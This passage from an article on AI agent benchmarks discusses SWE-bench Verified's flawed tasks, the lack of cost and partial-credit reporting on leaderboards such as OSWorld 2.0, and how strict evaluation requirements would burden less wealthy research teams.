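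OpenAI has moved to newer benchmarks. It reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 74.1% on DeepSWE v1.1, according to InfoQ (2026). On its launch page, OpenAI describes FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3 as saturated. Anthropic was still reporting SWE-bench Verified in June, four months after OpenAI had abandoned it, and gave a score of 95% for Fable 5. That score means the model failed only 25 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the roughly 82 that OpenAI's engineers had found flawed.

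Published results often still omit cost. The OSWorld 2.0 leaderboard has a cost column, but it reads "n/a" for the top five entries. Scores also need a label showing whether they include partial credit. On the same leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 completes 44% of the tasks and scores 78% with partial credit. InfoQ gives Astra's score as 72.6%, which would put it far ahead of Opus 5 if it counts only completed tasks but slightly behind if it includes partial credit.

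### Who can afford better tests?

Some researchers worry that strict requirements would do more harm than imperfect tests. The statistician David Donoho has called shared benchmarks the "secret sauce" of progress in machine learning, because strangers can work separately on the same problem and see whose method does better. Slides from a NeurIPS talk quote the computer scientist David Patterson as saying that good benchmarks settle debates and bring rapid progress, while bad ones can make progress "problematic". SWE-bench supports both views, since agents improved greatly on it before its faults made the leaders hard to compare.

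Strict requirements would also favour rich laboratories. The Princeton group left Claude Opus 4.1 out of its Online-Mind2Web tests because running it would have cost about $20,000. An average run of that benchmark cost over $450, so testing nine models five times each would cost more than $20,000. The same number of runs on ScienceAgentBench, which averaged $13 each, would cost about $600. The group relied on grants and on free model use from OpenAI and Google, whose models it was ranking.

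Some reforms burden researchers more than others. A university team that has already run its agent can report the scaffold, the number of runs and the cost at almost no extra expense, and can audit 50 tasks for about $15. Requiring five runs of every model or a week-long project with expert reviewers would exclude many such teams, though a company that already spends far more than that on training could easily pay.
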